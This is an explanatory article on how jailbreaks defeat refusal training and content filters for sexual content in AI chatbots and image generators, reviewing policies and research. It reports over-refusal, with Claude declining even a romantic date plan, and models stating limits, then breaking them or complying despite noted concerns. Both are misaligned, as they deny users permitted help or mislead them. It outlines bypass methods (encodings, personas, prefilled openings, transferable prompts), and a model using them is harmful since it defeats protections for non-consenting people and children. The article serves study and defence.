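# Jailbreaking of refusal training and content filters for sexual content in generative AI

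## What refusal training and content filters do, and what counts as a jailbreak

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request, called a prompt. Most companies that offer such systems to the public restrict the sexual material people can make with them. They do this mainly through refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, and content filters, which are separate programs that check what goes into the model and what comes out. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a system produce what these safeguards are meant to prevent. The term comes from smartphones, whose owners "jailbreak" them to remove the manufacturer's restrictions.

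It is harder to decide what safeguards should block in sexual content than in an area like nerve agents, where almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should refuse to give instructions. Developers disagree about whether a model should write erotic stories for adults, though they agree, at least in their stated policies, that it should not digitally undress a real person or sexualise a child. A filter for "explicit content" can easily fail to distinguish between these cases.

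### A request to a text system

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, includes an example in which a user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. The reply OpenAI wants keeps the tension but leaves out the explicit detail. Several safeguards help produce that reply.

The earliest safeguard is the developer's choice of the text a model learns from. OpenAI (2025) describes filtering child sexual abuse material out of its training data and reporting users who try to upload it. Filtering has limited effect on adult material, because removing every sexual passage would also remove a good part of the world's novels, medical writing and court reports. A large language model can therefore nearly always write the scene on the train.

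A prompt filter may check the request before the model generates anything. The crudest kind is a list of forbidden words. Such a list would block the train story, but also a pupil's question about what happens during intercourse. OpenAI's Model Spec marks a refusal of that question as a violation. Blocking a request that the rules allow is called a false refusal.

If the request passes, it reaches the model, where refusal training applies. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and at that point it will continue an erotic story as readily as a recipe. They then usually add two more stages of training.

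The first consists of example conversations, which people write themselves or edit from another model's drafts. Each pairs a request with the reply the developer wants, which for some requests is a refusal. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each example reply *y* more probable given its request *x*. Formally, it minimises −log p(*y* | *x*), summed over all the examples.

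Preference learning follows. The model produces two replies to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. The rater may be a person, or another model working from written rules. From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, which gives every reply a score *r*, such that the probability of a rater preferring reply A to reply B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two replies have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one, and a reply that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. The developer then tunes the language model towards replies that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A common shortcut skips the reward model and tunes the language model directly on the compared pairs. Comparisons allow finer distinctions than example refusals do, since raters can rank the suggestive train story above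 both the explicit version and a refusal.

Both stages of training change the probabilities of the model's responses rather than giving it a rule to look up. The change carries over to a new request only as far as that request resembles the training examples in ways the model has learned to recognize. The model mostly keeps its ability to write the explicit version. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec.

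An output classifier then checks the model's response and blocks anything that breaks the rules. It can catch content that the request gave no hint of, such as a romance that turns explicit on its third page. OpenAI runs classifiers on text, images and audio in real time and adds human review.

Providers can also act against a user's account. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reserves the right in its *Usage Policy* to warn users it suspects of violations and to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate their access. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* recommends that businesses building products on its models tie every upload to a user and send a stable identifier with requests, so that both OpenAI and the business can trace abuse to its source. These measures can't undo what a system has already generated, but they make repeated attempts riskier because each one leaves a log entry.

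### A request to an image system

Now suppose the user asks for a picture of a couple in bed. Many image generators sit behind a chatbot, so the request first reaches a language model with its own refusal training. If that model does not decline, it commonly expands the prompt into a detailed description for the image model, and the user may never learn of the change. Developers do this mainly to get better pictures, but it can also serve as a safeguard, because they can instruct the language model to leave out a real person's name or put the couple under a blanket.

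A prompt filter can check the original wording, the rewritten version or both. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark for image generators, sorts these filters into blacklists, which match words against a dictionary, and classifiers, which work on a numerical representation of the whole prompt. A classifier can recognise a sexual request that contains no forbidden word, but Zhang and colleagues note that it generalises poorly to content its training examples did not cover.

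The choice of training data probably matters more for pictures than for prose, because an image model that has seen few naked bodies will draw them badly. Zhang and colleagues gave plainly worded risky prompts to eight openly available models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a risky image for 98% of the prompts for explicit pornography, and PixArt-alpha for 21%. As they tested filters separately, a gap of that size must come largely from how the two developers built their models. They themselves take it as a sign that developers attend to pornography before other risks. (A developer can also change a finished model's weights so that it no longer produces a given concept, which researchers call concept erasure and a later section covers.)

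The output classifier runs last and checks the finished image, typically without using the prompt. Like most classifiers, it returns a score, say between 0 and 1, and the system blocks the image if the score is above a threshold the developer picks.

That choice determines which mistakes the classifier makes more often. In a made-up example, users generate 10,000 images, of which 100 break the rules. With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier catches 95 of the 100 but also blocks 198 (2%) of the 9,900 permitted images, so about two thirds of the images it blocks are permitted. With the threshold at 0.9, the same classifier might wrongly block only 20 images but let 30 bad ones through. The developer may set different thresholds for different content, with a low one for anything that might show a child and a higher one for adult nudity. Anthropic tells its users that being blocked does not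 by itself mean they have broken a rule, which is sensible advice for any system that uses a threshold.

Layered safeguards often share weaknesses because developers build them from similar examples and similar ideas of what a bad request looks like. A prompt that gets past one layer therefore has a better than average chance of getting past the next. Three safeguards that each missed one bad request in ten would together miss only one in a thousand if their misses were independent, but they would miss more if they shared weaknesses. In June 2026 a British AI security startup found that small, innocent-looking instructions got ChatGPT to produce images of sexual violence, according to The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), which relays a BBC report. OpenAI replied that it had several layers of protection and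 had now added safeguards against this type of prompt. If both accounts are right, the prompts worked despite the existing layers.

### Three kinds of sexual content

Much of the confusion about these safeguards comes from treating sexual content as one thing. Adult fiction and imagery of invented people harms nobody in the picture, because there is nobody in the picture. Whether to allow it is a policy choice for the developer, within whatever the local law on pornography requires. Non-consensual intimate imagery is another matter: real or synthetic intimate images of an identifiable person, made or shared without that person's consent. It includes the results of nudification, the use of AI to alter a picture of a real person so that the person appears undressed. Child sexual abuse material is illegal, and no developer treats it as a question of taste. (The legal definitions come in a later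 section.)

A nudity classifier has trouble with these distinctions because much of what separates the categories lies outside the image. A synthetic nude of an invented woman can get the same nudity score as one of a real colleague who never agreed to it. The classifier can also miss a nonconsensual image that contains no nudity, such as a synthetic picture of a real person in a bikini she never wore. Researchers' categories can leave out consent too. Zhang and colleagues drew on the usage policies of seven platforms and companies to define 14 types of risk, and they divide pornography into explicit and borderline, regardless of consent.

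Developers have additional tools against child abuse material. OpenAI uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against such material online. OpenAI announced a further detection tool in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* on 16 November 2026. No comparable list can exist for images like the colleague's picture, because anyone with a photograph online might be the person shown.

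### Where developers draw the line for adults

Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the SpaceX company that now runs xAI's chatbot Grok, all forbid users from making sexual depictions of real people without their consent and from sexualising children. Their rules on sexual depictions of fictional adults differ.

Anthropic has the strictest policy. The current version, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, has a separate section on sexually explicit content that forbids users to depict or request sex acts, generate content about fetishes or fantasies, or engage in erotic chats.

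OpenAI's rules on sexual content are in two documents. *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbids sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content but has no rule against adult erotica as such. The Model Spec instructs the model not to produce erotica, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate. OpenAI ranks its instructions by who may override them, and this one has "system" rank, so OpenAI can lift it for a particular product or age group, but users and outside developers cannot. On a strict reading, then, someone who coaxes an explicit story out of ChatGPT has broken the rule against circumventing safeguards but no rule about sexual content.

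SpaceXSI allows the most sexual content. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons" and pornographic depictions of people's likenesses, but not adult content about invented people. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) warns that Grok may respond with "sexual situations", depending on the features and prompts a user chooses. The minimum age for the service is 13, with a parent's permission.

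OpenAI has tried to loosen its own rules on sexual content. In February 2025 it relaxed the Model Spec to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts, as part of what it called a move away from "AI paternalism", Fortune (2025) reported. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, quotes the revised wording, under which "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". That October the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to have sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT. The plan, soon known as adult mode, would have allowed explicit text but not explicit images, audio or video, according to Parameter.

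OpenAI first scheduled the mode for December 2025, then for the first quarter of 2026, and in March 2026 postponed it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times, gives several reasons, including advisers' fears of unhealthy emotional attachment and some investors' view that the mode offered a "relatively small upside" for the risk to the company's reputation.

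One technical reason was that engineers found it harder than expected to get explicit material reliably out of models that OpenAI had built to avoid it. Another was that models trained on data that included sexual content also produced illegal scenarios, which were difficult to filter out. This is a second-hand account of internal work and deserves some caution. But it fits what one would expect of training by example, since the model has to infer from cases a rule that the developer can state in a sentence, such as allowing adult fiction but not illegal scenarios.

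The other obstacle was determining users' ages. OpenAI planned to estimate them from behaviour instead of checking documents, and in internal tests the estimates were wrong about 10% of the time. This raises the threshold problem again, because the system can deny a feature to an adult it mistakes for a child or give explicit material to a child it mistakes for an adult. The 10% figure does not separate these two kinds of error.

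OpenAI has since used age prediction for the opposite purpose. After adding principles for under-18s to the Model Spec in December 2025, it launched a stricter ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. The service enrols every under-18 it can detect and rules out romantic language (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). A wrong guess about an adult does much less harm there.

Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper column from September, reported that ChatGPT's adult mode still had no launch date and that the old restrictions remained in place. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), which summarizes the policy changes that followed, does not mention adult content.

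### What is and is not a jailbreak

What counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer's safeguards are meant to prevent. An explicit story about two fictional adults is evidence of a jailbreak if it comes from Claude, but may be an ordinary reply from Grok. A jailbreak also doesn't have to be especially clever. The instructions in the June 2026 case were small and looked harmless, but they count as a jailbreak because OpenAI had safeguards against the images they produced.

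A request counts as a jailbreak only if it gets around a safeguard. In January 2026, after users had made sexualised pictures of real people with Grok on a large scale (discussed in a later section), xAI announced that it had "implemented technological measures" against editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). If that block was new, as the announcement implies, people who had earlier made such edits simply by asking had not jailbroken that part of the system. Calling their requests jailbreaks would blame users' ingenuity for a fault in the system's design.

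Other outputs draw objections even though the developer permits them. Grok's "spicy" mode of July 2025 removed protections on adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* quotes Elon Musk as saying that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". Someone who dislikes such images is objecting to the company's policy, and better filters would not resolve that objection because they would still allow what the company permits.

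Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and choose which safeguards to run. Prompt filters and output classifiers are separate programs, so leaving them off is not a jailbreak. In the Stable Diffusion result above, the model was working as built when it produced explicit images for 98% of plainly worded prompts. Refusal training, however, changes the parameters themselves, so it remains in the downloaded model, and a prompt crafted to get past it is a jailbreak. Retraining the model until it stops refusing falls outside the definition, because the user has changed the model rather than defeated its safeguards with an input.

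### Counting successes

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of target requests for which it yields prohibited output. Studies differ on which of the two they count, so a rate is hard to interpret unless the study specifies this. If a jailbreak is tried ten times on each of 100 requests, and each attempt independently has a 10% chance of working, the expected rate is 10% by attempts but about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰) by requests, where one success in ten tries is enough. If the jailbreak instead always works on ten of the requests and never on the other ninety, both rates are 10%.

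Zhang and colleagues use a related measure, the risk ratio, for the plain prompts in their benchmark. They generate two images per prompt and count the prompt as successful if an automatic detector flags at least one. A model that draws a risky image half the time would score about 75%. The detector was right in 91.8% of cases, so the scores contain some error. The selection of prompts matters more, because the researchers discarded those that had failed to produce the intended content in a trial with two of the eight models. The percentages therefore cover only prompts already known to work on at least one model.

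Outsiders mostly have to rely on black-box tests, in which the tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs. These tests show the product as its users find it, with every layer switched on, but they make it hard to tell which layer did what. A refusal by the model and a block by a filter can look the same on the screen, and if the system quietly rewrites a prompt, the tester may notice only a dull picture. The tester also cannot see whether a safeguard exists at all. Sending the plain request before trying any jailbreak is a useful control. If the plain request already succeeds, a high success rate for the jailbreak is little evidence that it bypassed a safeguard.

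Terms of service also restrict who may test safeguards. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without its prior authorisation, and SpaceXSI exempts only its official testers and people with its written consent. An outside researcher who tests these companies' safeguards without permission can lose the account the test depends on.

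## Why safeguards fail, from theory and the analysis of models

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of jailbreaks, tracing them to two weaknesses in how developers train language models. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse, and some inputs make these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so those abilities extend to kinds of input that the safety training missed.

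### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Preference learning has such a conflict built in, because of its penalty for moving too far from the original model. If training balanced reward against penalty perfectly, then for any given request

odds of refusing after training = odds of refusing before training × e^(Δ/β),

where Δ is how much higher the reward model scores a refusal than a compliant reply, and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model originally refused a request once for every ten times it complied, and that Δ/β is 5. Since e^5 is about 148, the trained model refuses about 94% of the time. Now the user adds a harmless-looking demand about the form of the reply, and the demand makes a refusal such an unlikely continuation that the original odds drop to one in 10,000. The reward for refusing is as large as before, but the trained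 model refuses only about 1.5% of the time.

Mismatched generalisation affects the other factor in the formula, Δ. On an unfamiliar kind of input, Δ may effectively be close to zero, and the model then behaves much as it did before it learned to refuse.

If competing objectives explain a jailbreak, removing the conflict should make the jailbreak fail. Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, using 32 requests drawn from the companies' safety tests. GPT-4 gave prohibited answers to 25% of the requests when the prompt included one set of constraints on the form of the reply, and to none when those constraints were reversed.

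Mismatched generalisation predicts that a more capable model can be easier to jailbreak. When Wei and colleagues wrote requests in a particular text encoding, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand them, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave a prohibited answer to 34% of the requests. A filter that can't read the encoding can't flag the content of such requests. The researchers conclude that scale alone will not fix either weakness, and that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

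They could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models, so they describe their confirmation as indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the specific reasons for such failures "insufficiently understood". Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report support for mismatched generalisation in a newer OpenAI model, but their test was small and had no sexual category. The two labels are also so broad that almost any jailbreak can be fitted under one of them afterwards, so they are more useful for deciding where to look for weaknesses than for predicting which input will work.

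Requests for sexual content can easily create competing objectives. Developers train models to keep characters consistent, maintain a tone and advance the plot, and in a love story all of these can push the model towards a scene that the developer wants it to leave out.

### Refusals decided in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined where in a reply refusal training has its effect in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and it opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They then took the version of the model without safety training and inserted a refusal phrase at the start of its replies. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model trained only on general text already tends to continue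 a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can get most of its results by changing how replies begin.

To find out whether training really takes this shortcut, the researchers compared the trained and untrained models token by token along harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) ),

where p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the two models give to token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero where the models agree. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text grew longer. Whatever gets a reply past its opening words therefore meets little resistance from this kind of training. One would expect that to matter for stories that become explicit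 only late on.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the training data are part of the cause. People who write example replies don't start to help and then refuse halfway through. During preference learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never begins a reply harmfully, so it gets little practice at recovering from such a start.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why refusal training mainly changes the start of a reply. Training on a token with probability p raises the model's score for that token in proportion to 1 − p. If the model gives a refusal's first word a probability of 0.05 before refusal training, this factor is 0.95. Once the refusal has begun, the model may already give the next word a probability of 0.99, so the factor is only 0.01 and training hardly changes the rest of the reply.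 In the two Llama models they measured, these probabilities rose sharply after the opening but fell short of the near-certainty that the proof assumes, so the effect is real but weaker than the theorem predicts.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the imbalance to a different cause. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so training repeatedly corrects the parameters behind them, whereas a late token contributes only its own error. This explanation is compatible with Lyu and colleagues', but only theirs implies that a model would learn a lot from late tokens it did not expect. The remedy Qi and colleagues tried relies on such tokens. They trained models on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made the models more robust.

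Others have since extended the effect deeper into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that training in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the request and commits to a decision before it replies, which moves most of the change from the first words to that assessment. Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth is enough, because they could turn a long refusal into a harmful answer partway through. They argue that a model has to learn to recover at any point.

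Most of these measurements come from small open-weight models. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on a closed commercial model, because they would need the token probabilities from before and after its safety training.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Open-weight models also let researchers study a model's internals more directly. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space, and researchers can look for directions in that space associated with a behaviour. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found one such direction for refusal in each model it examined. Suppressing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and strengthening it made the model refuse harmless ones.

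Later researchers found that a direction separate from the refusal direction tracks whether a request is harmful. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined both directions during three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B. When the attacker had assigned the model a persona, the harm direction was active but the refusal direction was not. This looks like competing objectives, with the model detecting the harm but something else outweighing the refusal. When the attacker had disguised the request as computer code, neither direction was active, as mismatched generalisation would predict. The third kind, in which the attacker reworded the request, fits these explanations less well. Rewording suppressed the harm direction but left the refusal direction active, and the model still complied, so refusal must depend on more than the refusal direction.

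In the replies, both signals returned strongly as the model wrote harmful text under the persona and rewording attacks, but more weakly under the code attack. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes, but too late to change its response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) likewise found that signs of recognition in a model's internal state grow stronger as a harmful reply gets longer.

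"Recognises" may be too strong a word, because a direction that separates harmful text from harmless text could reflect the subject matter rather than anything like wrongness. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to sexual requests, since Chua and colleagues derived their direction from a general collection of harmful requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, though with a shared core.

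### Filters and generators that read the same prompt differently

In refusal training, one model both interprets the request and decides whether to refuse it. Image systems usually divide those jobs between a prompt filter, which allows or blocks the prompt, and a generator, which uses the prompt to guide the image. The two typically break text into tokens differently, represent it with different encoders, and are trained for different purposes, so they may interpret the same prompt differently. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call this problem the filter-generator discrepancy.

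Li and colleagues put this formally. Let A_F(x, c) stand for how recognisable a concept c, such as nudity, is to the filter in prompt x, and let A_G(x, c) stand for the same thing for the generator. The safeguard fails on an altered prompt x′ if

A_F(x′, c) ≪ A_F(x, c) while A_G(x′, c) ≈ A_G(x, c).

The filter has then largely lost sight of the concept, and the generator still draws it.

If the discrepancy comes from the general design of these systems rather than a quirk of one filter, prompts prepared against some models should also work against others. Li and colleagues prepared prompts using publicly available models, without querying the target systems. On average, about three in ten succeeded across six image pipelines, and 120 of the 150 underlying requests were for adult content. An attacker who prepares prompts this way generates no blocked requests for the provider to notice during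 the preparation.

Prompts can get past filters without being optimised to do so. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026) tested harmful prompts whose meaning depends on a particular culture. Between 94% and 98% of them got past both the prompt filter and the image filter on five open generators, compared with 84% to 91% of the control prompts. The filters were evidently weak against both kinds of prompt, but the difference suggests that they relied partly on surface cues that the culture-specific prompts lacked.

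An output classifier avoids the discrepancy because it checks the image itself and doesn't have to predict from the prompt what the generator will produce.

### Can filtering by meaning ever be complete?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter can reliably judge every possible output of a language model by its meaning. Part of their case rests on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. No filter could therefore detect every harmful program. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. It also has little to do with stories or pictures.

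Another argument applies even to outputs of limited length. If a model can encode its reply in a way that the user can reverse, prohibited content can reach the user as text that looks harmless to a filter. Any harmless-looking text might then be an encoding of something prohibited, so a filter that judged text by its recoverable meaning would have to block everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the model encodes accurately and that the filter has access only to the output and not to the encoding scheme.

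The argument with the most practical force is about assembly. Glukhov and colleagues write a prohibited output as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where each piece e is permissible and S is the structure that joins them. A user can ask for the pieces in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. Their example is malicious software built from functions that are each harmless. The filter does its job correctly every time, because no single conversation contains anything prohibited. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) makes a similar point in terms of information, and measures how much impermissible knowledge someone gains across several answers instead of asking whether any one answer is allowed.

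This works only if the user knows the structure, can obtain every piece and gains something from the model. Glukhov and colleagues concede that these conditions often fail. For example, a user could request an erotic story one permissible letter at a time, but would need to know the text already and so would gain nothing from the model.

Explicit images fit these assumptions poorly. A recipe or a computer program does its harm later, when someone uses it, whereas a classifier can inspect much of what makes a picture explicit in the picture itself. Users can build pictures in stages, and *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark, includes tasks in which a system combines two source images or refines one picture over four turns. But each stage produces a complete picture, which the service can check before releasing it. Someone who joins the parts in separate software avoids that check, but the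 generator has then supplied only the parts. The encoding argument would need a generator that could scramble an image precisely enough for the user to restore it, and developers do not train image generators to do this.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some language models no filter much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. They acknowledge that the models in the proof behave in contrived ways. They also observe that output filters are trivial to build wherever it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. Nudity comes fairly close to meeting that condition. Zhang and colleagues found that an image classifier performed well on pornographic pictures and worse on other risks. These theorems therefore do little to explain why an output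 classifier would let through an obviously explicit picture of an invented adult.

### What pixels and words cannot show

Safeguards for sexual content, including nudity classifiers, also face a simpler limit, which affects them more than safeguards for most other content. Some of what makes an image harmful can't be seen in it, and consent is the clearest example. If 900 of 1,000 intimate images were made with the subject's consent and 100 without, and nothing visible separates the two groups, a classifier that sees only pixels can't tell them apart. Blocking them all wrongly refuses 900 images, and allowing them all lets through 100 abusive ones. In general, if a share q of such images lacks consent, no classifier can have an error rate below the smaller of q and 1 − q, even with more training data or a larger model. A user's assurance that the person agreed doesn't help much either, because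 the system can't check it.

Identity is difficult to judge for a related reason. A filter might recognise a film star, but a private person's face looks much like an invented one, and a name in a story may belong to a character or to the user's neighbour. An uploaded photograph is better evidence that a real person is involved, but a system has to consider it together with the request. In nudification, the photograph is ordinary and the request about clothing might be fine for a cartoon or a shop mannequin; only the combination is abusive. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) tested whether four image-editing systems consider the two together, by pairing safe and unsafe pictures with three types of request. It found a systematic mismatch between how the systems handled text and images, which it attributes to safety mechanisms inherited from systems that dealt with only one of the two. The benchmark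 recorded whether a system accepted each request but did not examine the edited pictures, so its results show that the systems judged requests poorly, but not how much harmful material would have resulted.

A picture also does not establish a person's age, and an invented character has no age beyond what the words or drawing imply, so developers can only leave a wide margin for error when judging age. The same sentence may be proper in a medical answer or a court report but break the rules in a chat, and a filter that receives only the sentence cannot distinguish these cases.

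Since a system cannot tell whether a person consented, a developer can partly avoid the problem by having it decline any request that sexualises a real person. This protects people who never agreed, but it also turns away adults who want such pictures of themselves. Ordinary engineering can address this version of the problem, because a model or classifier can at least look for signs that a person is real.

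### Missing values or gaps in a learned behaviour

People can agree on how a safeguard failed and still disagree about what the failure implies about the model. Some take jailbreaks as evidence that models never acquired the values their developers intended. Others think the models have learned roughly the right behaviour, with gaps.

Many failures over sexual content can't help decide between theories of a model's values. If a filter misses a picture from an image generator that has had no refusal training, the filter has failed, and the failure isn't evidence about the generator's values. A chatbot that writes a love scene between two adults against its company's policy has broken a rule that a competing company doesn't share. The useful evidence comes from cases where a model trained to refuse helps with something almost everyone condemns, such as sexualising a real person against her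 will.

The LessWrong essay *jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment* argues that jailbroken models lack the values their developers tried to instill. Inner misalignment means that the objective a model has learned differs from the one its developer trained it for. The essay considers the rule that one should not help people do obvious and serious harm, which is simple, pervasive in training text, and reinforced by developers for years. A model that had learned this rule would apply it however a request was phrased or presented. Jailbroken models fail to do so even in unambiguous cases, and even when they appear to classify the request as harmful. The essay infers that they learned narrower rules that match the intended one on the training examples but differ from it elsewhere.

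The philosopher Millière (2025) argues in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that preference training only strengthens a model's dispositions to answer certain prompts in certain ways. In his account, people also fall for manipulation, but they can stop, notice that being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, and work out which matters more in the situation. This gap can remain in models that reason in writing before they answer. In Millière's examples, DeepSeek R1 noted a safety concern in its reasoning and complied anyway. A few examples from one early reasoning model cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a model can state a concern without acting on it. Chua and colleagues' finding that harm registers inside a model while it writes harmful text is consistent with this.

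A commenter on the essay *jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment* disputes its claim on two grounds. Many jailbreaks tell the model a false story in which helping would be the right thing to do, and the commenter argues that this deception works only because the model has some moral sense to appeal to. Other jailbreaks get the model to play a different character. The commenter holds that values belong to characters and not to the underlying model, so the usual assistant may be well-meaning even when another character complies. The essay's defenders reply that the safety of the whole system is what matters in practice, and that many jailbreaks involve no false belief.

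Models sort acceptable from unacceptable requests for millions of users, which Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* treats as evidence of real skill in normative reasoning. The online essay *stop posting prompt injections on twitter and calling it* regards prompt injections as misuse by clever users, not as misalignment in the model. *The AI Alignment Paradox* argues that good values can even make a model easier to subvert, because the more cleanly it separates good from bad internally, the easier it is for an adversary to push it from one to the other. However, the paper's example involves tampering with the model's internal state, which ordinary chatbot users cannot do.

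Chua and colleagues' result also supports this view. If the model detects harm but fails to act on it, it lacks a connection between detecting harm and acting on it. When they trained two models to make that connection, average attack success fell more than fourfold. Behaviour alone allows even more explanations. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) notes that a jailbreak could occur because the model learned a safety goal imperfectly, or because it behaves well only when it believes it is being observed.

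The two main readings make different predictions about repair. If a model has the right values with some gaps, training against known jailbreaks should also protect it against unfamiliar ones. Training should protect against little beyond the jailbreaks it covers if the model has learned only narrow substitutes for those values. Wei and colleagues' tests favoured the second prediction. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, a type Anthropic had apparently trained it to resist, but other methods still got it to comply with every request. This result comes from one model in 2023. A test better suited to sexual content would vary what the request says about consent. A model that writes a sexual scene about a real person after a false assurance that she agreed may have been deceived. If the request makes it plain that she did not agree and the model still writes the scene, deception cannot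 explain it.

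## Experiments on text models asked for sexual content

*Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025) compared how four chatbots replied to the same 32 prompts in April and May 2025. The chatbots were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Twenty prompts were romantic or sexual, with five at each of four levels of explicitness, from a romantic evening to a graphic description of sex. Eight asked for information about topics such as safe sex and consent, and four had nothing to do with sex. Lai scored the replies to the romantic and sexual prompts from 0, for a complete refusal, to 4, for a reply that described or strongly implied sexual activity.

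### Four chatbots, four patterns of refusal

Claude refused all twenty requests, including one to plan a romantic date. GPT-4o went along with romantic requests in some detail but politely redirected the conversation as they became more explicit. Gemini wrote romantic scenes at the two lowest levels of explicitness, gave mixed responses at the third and refused all five graphic requests.

DeepSeek responded inconsistently to requests at the same level. In some replies it promised to stay respectful but then described sexual touching, which Lai calls performative refusal. Qi and colleagues found that a model tends to continue a refusal once it has begun one, but a promise to be respectful isn't a refusal, so it doesn't commit the model to stopping.

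Responses to one mildly suggestive request scored 0 for Claude, 1 for GPT-4o and 4 for both Gemini and DeepSeek. Gemini and DeepSeek therefore wrote something more explicit than the user had asked for, and a filter that checked only the prompt would have found little to block.

Lai takes such differences as evidence of an "ethical implementation gap" between companies. But some of the gap may reflect different policies on erotica. DeepSeek's replies are better evidence of a fault, because the model broke limits it had just stated.

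The study is small, as Lai acknowledges. If a chatbot refuses five requests out of five, its true refusal rate for such requests could still be as low as 55%, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Claude refused all twenty requests, but its true rate could still be as low as 86%. The sample prompts for the first three levels also ask the chatbot to play the user's girlfriend. Claude's standard reply declined romantic role-play and offered help with other creative writing, so its perfect record may be better evidence of how it handles role-play than of how it handles sexual content in general.

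The DeepSeek results need particular caution. Lai describes one of its replies as explicit engagement, but the score for the same prompt is 1, meaning a polite refusal. For another prompt, the paper quotes two different replies, a flat refusal and a performative one. Either Lai sent some prompts more than once or some of the labels are wrong.

### Scores for newer models

Developers have since replaced these models. Most of the evidence on their successors comes from system cards (Google calls them model cards), in which developers report how they tested a model before release.

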